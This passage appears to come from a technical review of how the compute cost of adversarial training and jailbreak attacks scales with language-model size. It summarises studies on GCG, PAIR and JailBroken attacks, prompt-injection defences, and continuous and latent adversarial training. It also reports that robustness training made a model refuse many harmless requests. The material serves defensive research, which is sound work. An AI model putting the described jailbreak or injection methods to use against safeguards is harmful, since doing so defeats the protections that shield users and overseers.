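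The estimates at 2% rest on few cases, since 2% of the 500 test emails is ten emails. Doubling compute also burdens the two sides differently, because the defender trains once while the attacker runs a search for every input. The final training round runs 64 attack iterations on each of 200 emails, for a total of 12,800, which is equivalent to 100 attacks of 128 iterations. But an attacker with a 2% success rate has to try about 50 emails to get one past the filter. Whether defense is practical therefore depends on how many attacks a model will face, which the slope does not capture.

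Adversarially trained models also do worse against attacks that differ from those in training. When Howe and colleagues moved the added string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning.

### The cost of attacking chat models of different sizes

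In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured attack compute on chat models, which answer in free text. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and allowed up to ten steps per request. A separate 8-billion-parameter language model judged every reply. The attacked models had received ordinary safety training but, as far as is known, no adversarial training with GCG.

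The attacks included GCG, JailBroken and PAIR. JailBroken disguises the request with one of eight preset methods, chosen at random, such as placing it in a role-play or encoding it as a string of letters and digits. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure. The table shows the average compute used per request, in trillions of FLOPs, by the time half of the requests had succeeded, and the success rate after ten steps.

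| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase | Success after ten steps, 0.5 billion | Success after ten steps, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% | 97% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% | 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that increasing model size protects well against gradient-based attacks but poorly against attacks that need little compute. The success rates after ten steps support this: GCG's fell 26 points from the smallest model to the largest, while JailBroken's fell only 5.

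The compute figures support it less than they appear to, because most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a larger model. Each GCG step runs 128 candidate strings through the target model, so its compute rises almost in proportion to the target's size, which grew about 15-fold. Between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, GCG's compute rose 2.3-fold, no faster than the size of the model.

In each JailBroken step, the target writes one reply and the judge evaluates it. The judge has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest target and reads the whole reply, so it accounts for nearly all the compute at that size, and its compute doesn't depend on the target's size. JailBroken's compute would less than double from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters if the number of steps and the length of the texts stayed the same. It rose 2.8-fold, so with texts of equal length, the number of steps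 must have grown by about half or more. The same reasoning gives an increase of at least a third for GCG. The number of steps needed to reach a 50% success rate may therefore have grown by a similar factor for both attacks.

Training can affect a model's vulnerability to attack almost as much as size does. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version from every stage of its training. Ten steps of GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, but on 54% after the final stage. This 23-point difference is almost as large as the one between Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

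An attacker can also save compute by searching for attacks on a smaller model than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The strings worked on 15% of requests and never approached 50%, however long the search ran. This is still well above the 2% threshold that Howe and colleagues used, and the search ran on a model one sixteenth the size of the target. Howe and colleagues predict that attacks on large models will come to require more compute than defense, but they assume that the attacker runs GCG on the target itself.

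### From classifiers to chat models

Howe and colleagues used classifiers to compare models across three orders of magnitude in size. A two-way choice has one correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether an attack has worked, and a model with 7.6 million parameters can do the task. The range of usable sizes is much narrower for chat models. The team also tested Qwen2.5-Instruct on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Before any attack, the model with 0.5 billion parameters refused only 56% of them, and only models with 3 billion or more refused over 90%.

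On this test, larger models were consistently more robust to GCG. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training, which would fit their finding that larger models need fewer examples. But they did not vary the safety training or adversarially train these models. The trend could also be due to larger models understanding the requests better, or to other differences in their training.

The classifier results apply directly to some uses, such as spam filters and many of the filters that companies place around chat models to screen requests and replies. Adding a string of tokens is a realistic way to attack these classifiers, although a real attacker could also reword the text.

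Protecting a chat model is a different problem because the attacker may change the entire request. JailBroken and PAIR do this, and they succeeded on more than 90% of requests even with the 7-billion-parameter model. Robustness to one kind of attack may not help with another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of a 4-billion-parameter chat model with additional safety training on natural-language attacks. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, PAIR's success rate after ten steps was lower on this version than on the original (75% versus 98%), but GCG's was higher (67% versus 36%).

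A chat model must also keep answering harmless questions. In the Spam experiments, accuracy on clean emails would reveal a classifier that labels everything spam. A chat model that refuses every request would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests, so a measurement of the examples or FLOPs needed to reach a fixed attack success rate should include a second target for useful answers.

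Each attacked example will take more compute as chat models grow, too, because every step of the search runs the model. We don't know whether the number of examples will fall with size as it did on Spam, since Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training only on classifiers.

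## How fast the cost grows with model size in text models

On the spam task, larger Pythia classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more FLOPs than smaller ones. Canale analyzed the results that Howe and colleagues released for eight models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and found that the total compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters.

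Canale publicly registered the target, the analysis code and the rule for interpreting the exponent before he examined any outcomes, so he could not pick the target that gave the neatest result. The direction of the result was expected, though, because Howe and colleagues had already reported it.

### The target and the cost of reaching it

A model reaches Canale's target at the first tested checkpoint that meets three conditions:

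- GCG with 128 iterations has an attack success rate of at most 10%.
- The rate is still at most 10% at the next tested checkpoint.
- Accuracy on clean emails is within 2 points of its value before adversarial training.

The second condition excludes brief dips during training. The third excludes models that resist attack by giving every email the same label.

The cost of reaching a target attack success rate, such as 10%, is all the compute used up to that point, including the search for attacks. Howe and colleagues tested their models only every few rounds, so each cost is known only as a range. For example, if the attack success rate is 14% after 2 × 10^16 FLOPs and 8% at the next test, after 4 × 10^16, the model crossed 10% somewhere in between. Using the upper end of the range for every run would overstate the costs, possibly by different factors at different model sizes.

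### Fitting the exponent

Canale's model of the cost B is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

ln B = a + α × ln N + ε

Here α is the scaling exponent, a sets the overall level, and ε is random variation between runs, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. For a run whose cost lies between L and U, the model gives the probability of that interval:

Φ( (ln U − a − α × ln N) / σ ) − Φ( (ln L − a − α × ln N) / σ )

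Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The fitted values of a, α and σ maximize the product of these probabilities over all 16 runs.

The fitted σ was 0.59, which means that the compute a run used typically differed from the line's prediction by a factor of about 1.8. With this σ, the example model's interval has a probability of 44% if the line predicts 3 × 10^16 FLOPs for that model, but only 6% if it predicts 10^17.

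The confidence interval for α contains every value that, after refitting a and σ, makes the data nearly as probable as the best fit does. With so few runs, the usual cutoff for "nearly" makes the interval too narrow. In Canale's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true exponent 95% of the time did so only 90–92% of the time. He used a wider cutoff based on Student's t distribution, which raised this to 93–96%.

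### Results on the spam task

The largest model has 342 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows what the fitted exponents imply for a 342-fold increase in parameters and for a doubling.

| Quantity needed for the target | Exponent | 95% interval | Model twice as large | Model 342 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 52% more | 33 times more |
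| Training examples | −0.42 | −0.52 to −0.31 | 25% fewer | 12 times fewer |
| Share of pretraining compute | −0.40 | −0.58 to −0.22 | 24% less | 10 times less |

The last column is 342 raised to each exponent (342^0.60 is about 33, and 342^0.42 is about 12). The share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

These ratios are uncertain, with intervals of 12 to 95 times as much compute for the largest model as for the smallest, and 6 to 21 times fewer examples. But total compute clearly increased with model size (p < 0.001 against constant compute), so needing fewer examples did not offset the larger model's extra compute per example.

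The two exponents are consistent. If compute per example grew in proportion to N, total compute would grow as N^(1 − 0.42), or N^0.58. The fitted exponent of 0.60 implies that compute per example grew about 12% more than model size over the whole range. Larger models faced stronger attacks in each round, which would have this effect. The effect is small because the smaller models trained for more rounds and so also faced fairly strong attacks before reaching the target. The difference of 0.02 is also well within the error of either estimate.

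The interval for compute is wider than the one for examples, probably because the attacks strengthen during each run, so extra rounds increase compute by a larger factor than they increase the number of examples. For the smallest model, going from 12 to 24 rounds doubles the number of examples but raises the total number of GCG iterations from 169 to 472, a factor of 2.8.

### Why "scaling helps" is a relative verdict

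Canale describes the spam result as "scaling helps", even though the larger models used more compute, because he compares that compute with a budget that grows with the model. If the compute grows as N^α and the budget as N^β, the compute takes up a shrinking share of the budget whenever α is below β. For the Pythia models, pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, so β is 1.

With α = 0.60, a model ten times larger needs four times as much compute for adversarial training, but as a share of pretraining compute, this is only 40% of the smaller model's share. If the comparison were with a fixed number of FLOPs instead, β would be 0 and the same α would favor the smaller model.

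Under his registered rule, Canale calls a result "scaling helps" only if the whole confidence interval lies below 0.9. He widened the intervals to account for running eight analyses, one for each combination of four tasks and two kinds of training attack. On the spam task, the adjusted interval is 0.30 to 0.89, so the result only just qualifies.

### Other tasks and a weaker training attack

Total compute also grew more slowly than model size on the other three tasks when the models trained against GCG.

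| Task | Model sizes | Runs | Exponent for total compute | 95% interval | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| IMDB | 7 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 33 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| WordLength | 7 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

IMDB and PasswordMatch also count as "scaling helps", while WordLength is undetermined because its adjusted interval extends above 0.9. The adjusted interval for IMDB just includes 0, so a constant total cost is still barely possible. Canale left out the smallest model for IMDB and WordLength because it classified fewer than 90% of clean inputs correctly. His registered code produced the adjusted interval only for the spam task, and he calculated the others afterwards with the same method.

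None of the models trained against RandomToken reached the target. Reaching it would take more compute than these runs used, if more of the same training could reach it at all, so an exponent can't be estimated from these runs. The exponent of 0.60 is for training against GCG, and training against a different attack could have a different exponent or none.

### Sensitivity to the target and the runs

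Most changes to the analysis lowered the exponent for the spam task slightly:

| Change | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Target of 5% | 0.58 |
| Target of 20% | 0.47 |
| Test attack of 32 or 64 iterations | 0.50 |
| No confirmation at the next checkpoint | 0.61 |
| First or second run at each size only | 0.65 or 0.55 |
| Any one model size left out | 0.55 to 0.66 |

The result does not depend on any single model or choice of target, but two runs at each size are still very few. Canale calculates that estimating an exponent to within 0.1 from eight sizes over a 160-fold range requires knowing the cost at each size to within about 19%. The spam runs cover a wider range but vary by a factor of 1.8. With only one run at each size, either set of runs would have led to a verdict of "undetermined".

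The training recipe is a more serious problem, since it strengthened attacks faster for larger models, which plausibly biased the exponent downward. Among the four smallest models, which shared one schedule, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Across that interval, a model 16 times larger might need anywhere from about a third as much total compute to 11 times as much.

### The embedding table and the smallest models

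The FLOP estimates may also make the exponent too low. Each classifier has an embedding table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the source of the 2N rule, leaves the table out of N. The Pythia estimates seem to include it, since compute per example grew almost exactly in proportion to the full parameter count.

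The embedding table makes up about 5% of the parameters in the largest classifier in the reanalysis, but about 6.4 million of the 7.6 million in the smallest. Leaving it out of the parameter count would cut the smallest model's estimated adversarial training compute to about a sixth. Its estimated pretraining compute would stay about the same, because during pretraining the model also had an output layer as large as the table. That layer does take part in the arithmetic, and the classifier lacks it.

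With this correction, the smallest model would reach the target using about 0.05% of its pretraining compute instead of 0.3%, while the largest would still use about 0.03%. The exponent for total compute would rise from 0.60 to roughly 0.9. If its interval were as wide as the published one, the exponent would be indistinguishable from 1, and the spam result would no longer count as "scaling helps". The same correction would add 0.2 to 0.3 to the other tasks' exponents, which would still be below 1. The correction would not affect the number of examples.

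Canale also measured size without the embedding table, which gave an exponent of 0.45. The exponent falls because only the measure of size changes, so the same 33-fold rise in estimated compute is spread over a 2,100-fold range of sizes.

### Whether the exponent rises with size

A single exponent describes the whole range of model sizes only if the slope is constant. In the spam data, the slope seemed to get steeper as the models grew, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

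Canale proved that the slope must rise with size if the cost is a sum of several power laws with different exponents. Suppose 90% of the smallest model's cost grows as N^0.4 and the other 10% grows in proportion to N. The combined slope is 0.46 at the smallest size and 0.87 at 342 times that size, where the second part makes up most of the cost. A single power law drawn through these two sizes has an exponent of 0.65 and predicts that a model another 100 times larger would cost 20 times as much, but in this example it would cost 80 times as much. Nobody has shown that the cost of adversarial training is such a sum, and a part that levels off as models grow would lower the slope instead.

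To check the fit, Canale refitted the line without the largest model and used it to predict that model's cost. Both of the model's runs fell within the 95% prediction interval. But costs vary so much between runs that the interval extends from about a quarter of the predicted cost to about four times it, so only a sharp change in slope would have put the runs outside it. The reanalysis does not include the 6.7- and 11.6-billion-parameter classifiers that Howe and colleagues also trained.

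In his own experiments, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters to choose safe answers to two-choice questions about matters such as seeking power or wealth. This was ordinary fine-tuning with no attack, but every model had the same recipe. The number of examples needed fell with parameter count N as N^−0.52, so larger models can need fewer examples even when the recipe is the same. Total compute grew as N^0.48 over the whole range but as N^0.71 from 3 billion parameters up.

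Canale also trained the models to avoid false answers, with a target rate of at most 10%. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When he instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the compute exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The target for the Pythia models is also a fixed rate, so part of the larger models' advantage on some tasks may likewise come from starting closer to the target.

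### Robustness and size in dense retrieval

Search systems provide another test of how robustness changes with model size. In dense retrieval, a language model converts queries and documents into lists of numbers, and the system ranks the documents by how well their numbers match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained such systems from BERT, an older family of language models, in sizes from 0.5 million to 82 million parameters. They used up to 480,000 pairs of English web queries and relevant passages.

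The attack replaces important words in a document with synonyms to raise its rank. For each of 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues attacked nine documents that originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th. They measured performance by contrastive entropy, a loss that compares a relevant passage with 256 randomly chosen ones. The system's scores give the relevant passage a probability p, and the loss is −ln p. (The paper's formula omits the logarithm and minus sign, but lower values are better in its graphs.) A system that scores every passage equally has a loss of ln 257, or about 5.5, and a loss of 0.22 corresponds to a probability of 80%.

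Without adversarial training, robustness to this attack tended to improve with size, but too irregularly for Liu and colleagues to fit a curve. Howe and colleagues saw similar irregularity in classifiers before adversarial training. After adversarial training, the retrieval results followed a smooth curve:

loss = (c/s)^p + δ

Here, s is the number of parameters or training pairs, c is a constant, p is now the exponent, and δ is the loss that remains however large s becomes. R² is the share of the variation that the curve explains.

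| What varies | Test | c | Exponent p | Floor δ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Attacked documents | 694,000 | 1.14 | 0.22 | 0.908 |
| Parameters | Ordinary ranking | 834,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Training pairs | Attacked documents | 2,810 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.995 |
| Training pairs | Ordinary ranking | 3,740 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.986 |

The exponent of 1.14 describes how fast the loss falls when the model grows and the data stay fixed. It can't be compared with Canale's 0.60, which describes how fast the cost of reaching a fixed target rises. Doubling the parameters removes about 55% of the loss above the floor, and doubling the training pairs about 43%. Most of the benefit of size comes at small sizes, with the fitted loss above the floor falling from 1.45 at 0.5 million parameters to 0.05 at 10 million and 0.004 at 82 million.

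Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on data, while ordinary ranking depends more on model size. Their results for unfamiliar kinds of documents support this, but their results for attacked documents suggest the opposite. Robustness to attack improves faster with model size than ordinary ranking does (exponents of 1.14 and 0.87) and slightly more slowly with data (0.80 and 0.87).

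The two robustness curves also give different losses at a point where they should agree. For the 82-million-parameter model with nearly all the training data, the size curve gives a loss of 0.22 and the data curve gives 0.09, so combining them to calculate how many examples each model size needs would be unreliable. Liu and colleagues did not measure how training or attack compute scales.

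## Cheaper attacks for training language models

Canale's exponents for adversarial training come from runs against GCG, in which searching for attack strings took almost all of the compute. Several groups have replaced this search with a few gradient steps on the numbers that represent the text inside the model. Depending on the comparison, this cuts the compute per training example by a factor of five to more than a hundred. How it affects the growth of total compute with model size depends on how many examples models of each size need when trained this way, and hardly anyone has tested that.

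### Why searching over tokens takes so much compute

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, ways to choose ten added tokens. The gradient is less helpful for choosing tokens than for changing images, because a new token's embedding can be so far from the old one's that the gradient no longer predicts the loss. GCG therefore has to run the model on many candidate strings at every iteration.

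R2D2 (Mazeika and others, 2024) trains chat models against GCG attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each R2D2 attack, or about 513 forward passes per iteration. Their own attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, about 128 times fewer in total.

### Gradient steps on embeddings

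Continuous adversarial training does not require the attacked input to consist of real tokens. The attack adds a small vector δᵢ, of length at most ε, to the embedding of each token i in the prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding in their experiments.

The training data pair each harmful request x with a safe answer y, such as a refusal, and a harmful answer ŷ. Writing E(x) for the embeddings of the request and p for the probability the model gives to an answer, the attack looks for

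δ* = the allowed δ that maximizes log p( ŷ | E(x) + δ )

It does this with ten steps of PGD. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ:

min over θ of E[ −log p( y | E(x) + δ* ) + log p( ŷ | E(x) + δ* ) ] − E[ log p( y′ | x′ ) ]

The first term makes the safe answer more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term uses ordinary requests x′ with helpful answers y′, because a model trained on the first two alone can learn to refuse everything.

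The altered embeddings usually match no token, so nobody could type such an attack. The method is useful only if robustness to it carries over to text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on five chat models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of harmful requests after continuous training and on 40% after R2D2. Fine-tuning another model the same way but without the attack did not make it more robust, so the perturbations matter. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the protection carries over to text.

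Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single attack step, as in fast adversarial training of image classifiers. The resulting model was about as robust as one trained with ten steps and slightly less useful on ordinary tasks.

The paper reports a 299-fold saving over a whole training run for a variant that needs no ordinary conversations. That variant took 553,000 passes, compared with 166 million for R2D2. The paper lists only 234,000 passes for the method described above, which can't be right, because the attacks alone take about a million (780 steps, with 64 examples per step and 20 passes per example). The saving for that method is therefore closer to 150-fold.

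### Gradient steps on hidden states

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into its early layers f, which turn the input into hidden states, and its remaining layers g:

min over θ of the sum over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ) ]

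If f only looks up embeddings, this is continuous training. Casper and colleagues chose deeper layers because hidden states represent more abstract features than tokens do, so doing so might trigger a failure even when no one knows an input that causes it. In their image classification tests, perturbing hidden states gave a clearly better balance of robustness and ordinary accuracy than perturbing the input. On a text classifier, the improvement over perturbing embeddings was only about 1%.

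Their attack pushed the model away from the right answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead pushed it towards a specific harmful answer and perturbed four layers as well as the embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, a chat model from Meta, GCG succeeded 3.9% of the time after plain refusal training and 0.9% after their method. PAIR succeeded 14.3% of the time after plain refusal training and 3.3% after their method.

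Their method took 9 times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore needed about 700 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. The gap is smaller in GPU hours because a GPU can evaluate many of GCG's candidate strings at once, while PGD steps have to run one after another.

### A low-rank defence and a smaller model to attack

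He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to further reduce the compute needed for latent training. They trained classifiers on IMDB film reviews and compared their method with ordinary latent training and with the token-search recipe of Howe and colleagues. The table gives compute per step in trillions of FLOPs. A step covers one 512-token training example and its share of the attack search. The percentages are GCG success rates after adversarial training. Before adversarial training, GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time on every model.

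| Model | Token search | Latent training | He and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750 (58%) | 167 (2%) | 140 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 331 (35%) | 66 (10%) | 39 (26%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 162 (19%) | 29 (14%) | 20 (33%) |

Latent training took 5 to 22 times less compute per step than token search. This gap is smaller than the one with R2D2, probably because Howe and colleagues train on each attacked example several times. The test attack was weak because it ran for ten GCG iterations instead of the usual 128, and it covered only 100 reviews.

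The new method saves compute in two ways. The first is to freeze the model and train only a small correction to the hidden state h at one layer:

new h = h + Rᵀ( Wh + b − Rh )

The matrix R picks out 64 directions in the hidden state h, which has 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. W and b determine the new values along those directions, and the rest of h stays the same. This leaves about half a million parameters to train, or 0.0066% of the model. Training needs no gradients for the other parameters, and the backward pass can stop at the corrected layer. The correction has to cover all the text under attack. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20.

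The second way to save compute is to run the attack on a smaller copy of the model. He et al. make this copy by removing neurons from the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and drop the lowest-scoring quarter. They then run eight PGD steps on the copy and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. On Pythia-1.4B, this cut compute per step by about a fifth but raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Dropping the lowest-scoring half raised it to 89%. Dropping a random quarter raised it to 95%, so the choice of neurons matters a great deal.

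Together, the two changes reduce compute by an average of 29.6% compared with latent training. The reduction for Llama is only 16%, but this may be an underestimate. The paper's formula gives 140 trillion FLOPs if the attack runs on the full model. With a quarter of the feed-forward neurons removed, it gives about 118 trillion, which is 29% less than latent training.

Even a 29% saving is small compared with what latent training had already saved. In the token-search runs, the search took more than 97% of the compute, but in latent training the attack takes only about two thirds. Removing the attack would therefore cut compute per example by at most a factor of three. The lower-compute method also produces less robust models. If it needed 20% more steps than latent training to reach the same success rate on Llama, the published saving would disappear. He and colleagues did not measure how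 many steps it needs.

Latent training also failed on one task, the string-comparison task PasswordMatch. GCG still succeeded against Pythia-1.4B 88% of the time after latent training, compared with 52% after the lower-compute method and 4% after token search. The inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens change them drastically. Training on small perturbations of hidden states seems to prepare the model poorly for such large changes.

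### Why the three sizes show no trend

In the table above, latent training looks more effective on larger models, with GCG's success rate falling from 14% to 10% to 2%. For token search the order is reversed, and the success rate rises from 19% to 35% to 58%. Neither pattern can count as an effect of size, because much else differed:

- The three models come from different families, with different architectures and pretraining data.
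- Token search ran for four rounds on Pythia, seven on Qwen and five on Llama, depending on the available compute.
- Llama trained on batches of four examples instead of eight and at a quarter of the learning rate, because its accuracy on clean reviews would otherwise have collapsed. Its 58% may simply reflect too little training.
- For latent training, He and colleagues picked the best layer and perturbation limit for each model. The limits were 0.5 for Pythia, 1.5 for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama.

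Llama has 5.7 times as many parameters as Pythia by the paper's count. A step of latent training takes 5.8 times as much compute on Llama, roughly in line with its size, but a step of training with token search takes 23 times as much. Llama's smaller batches account for a factor of two, since they spread each round's search over half as many training examples. The slightly stronger attacks in Llama's fifth round add about 10%. Neither size nor these settings explain the remaining factor of nearly two.

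### Contrary evidence from prompt injection

Continuous training did not help in a recent study of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in emails, web pages or other material an AI agent reads. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) started from a defence that trains a model on fixed injections written from templates, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. They then added ten adjustable embeddings to each injection and optimized them for five or ten steps before each update. They tried three positions for the embeddings, which made six configurations in all.

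On Llama-3.1-8B, the six configurations had attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on the fixed text attacks alone. Ten steps worked better than five in every position, but some of the models lost much of their general ability. The model trained with ten steps and the embeddings between sentences had an attack success rate of 2.2%, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was 25.9% instead of 46.7%.

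However, the test favoured training on fixed attacks because its injections also came from templates. The model trained on fixed text was almost perfectly secure on that test, but a search that evolved its injections over up to 800 attempts broke it in 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues don't report how the six continuous models did against such a search, so we know that continuous training added nothing against simple injections, but not whether it would have helped against stronger ones. They also tested only one model and one training loss.

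They returned to text attacks. The fastest gradient-based text attacks take about one GPU-minute per example, or around 320 GPU-hours for one attack on each of their 19,157 training examples. They chose PAIR instead, with 240 attempts per example, and ran the searches for a whole batch in parallel. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus calls to commercial models that wrote and judged the injections. The success rate of the 800-attempt search fell from 89% to 29%, and to 12% with a new loss that compares the model's answers with those the undefended model gives when there is no injection.

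### Combining text attacks with gradient steps

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combined the two kinds of attack. Half of the time, their method perturbs the embeddings of a plain harmful request. The other half, it first has a language model rewrite the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The set of attacks for a request x is therefore

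{ x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Rewriting takes little compute and moves the starting point to text that a real attacker might use. The gradient steps then search near that text.

To measure robustness, Dékány and colleagues ran a set of attacks on 40 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if at least one attack succeeded. The table gives this worst-case success rate and the estimated cost of training.

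| Model | Continuous training | MixAT | MixAT with some GCG attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5% | 15.0%, $11 | 7.5%, $80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5%, $32 | 25.0%, $8 | 15.0%, $64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5%, $57 | 15.0%, $30 | 5.0%, $243 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5%, $113 | 7.5%, $53 | not tested |

MixAT took less compute than continuous training partly because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. The last column shows that generating only 10% of the examples with GCG raised the training time on Qwen2.5-14B from 3 hours to more than 24, so token search took almost nine tenths of the time.

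Training for this robustness also makes the models refuse more harmless requests. On a test of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, MixAT lowered the share that Qwen2.5-32B answered from 99% to 47%. With continuous training, the share fell to 42%, so the problem is not specific to MixAT.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, get more out of the same attacked examples by giving more weight to those with higher loss. An example with loss L is weighted in proportion to exp(L/τ), where τ adjusts during training. With τ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 1. On Mistral-7B, adding this weighting to one continuous method lowered the average attack success rate from 44% to 21% with similar compute. The weighting also worked when added to MixAT. The study tested only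 four models, all with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters.

### Comparisons within one model family

The two Qwen2.5 models in the MixAT experiments are the only pair of sizes from one family in these studies. After 300 training steps each, the worst-case attack success rate was 15% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 7.5% for the 32-billion-parameter one. This suggests that larger models gain more from the same amount of training, but the difference is six successful requests against three, which could be due to chance, and GCG alone succeeded slightly more often on the larger model. Training took 1.75 times as long on the larger model, which has a little over twice as many parameters. Dékány and colleagues did not record how many steps either model needed to reach a given success rate, so the results give no estimate of sample or compute efficiency.

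Attacks that use less compute don't necessarily change how training compute scales with model size N. The compute per example grows roughly in proportion to N whether the attack searches over tokens or perturbs embeddings or hidden states, so switching attacks changes the scaling exponent only if it changes how fast the number of examples needed falls with N. On the spam task, that number fell as N^−0.42 under GCG. Nobody has measured the rate for continuous or latent training, and it could well be different, since the same ε may produce attacks of different strength on different models.

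Searching for attacks on a small model and training a larger one on them could change the exponent, because the search would no longer take more compute as the trained model grows. Suppose the search takes 70 times as much compute as the training update, as in the spam experiments. If the small model's update takes one unit, each example takes it 71 units. A model ten times larger would take 710 units per example with its own search, but only 70 + 10 = 80 with attacks from the small model. If it also needed 62% fewer examples than the small model, in line with N^−0.42, its total compute would be less than half the small model's. The advantage would fade at much larger sizes, where the training updates take most of the compute.

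This calculation assumes that attacks made for a smaller model are as useful for training the larger model as attacks made for it, and the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues reused the injections from their 8-billion-parameter run to train Qwen3.6-27B in 56 GPU-hours, with no new search. With their new loss, the 800-attempt search succeeded on 13% of cases, almost the same as on the smaller model. With DPO, it succeeded on 61%, compared with 29% on the smaller model, which had trained on attacks made for it. In the MixAT experiments, generating all the attacks in advance on the untrained model, rather than generating new ones during training, roughly doubled the worst-case success rate on both Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B.
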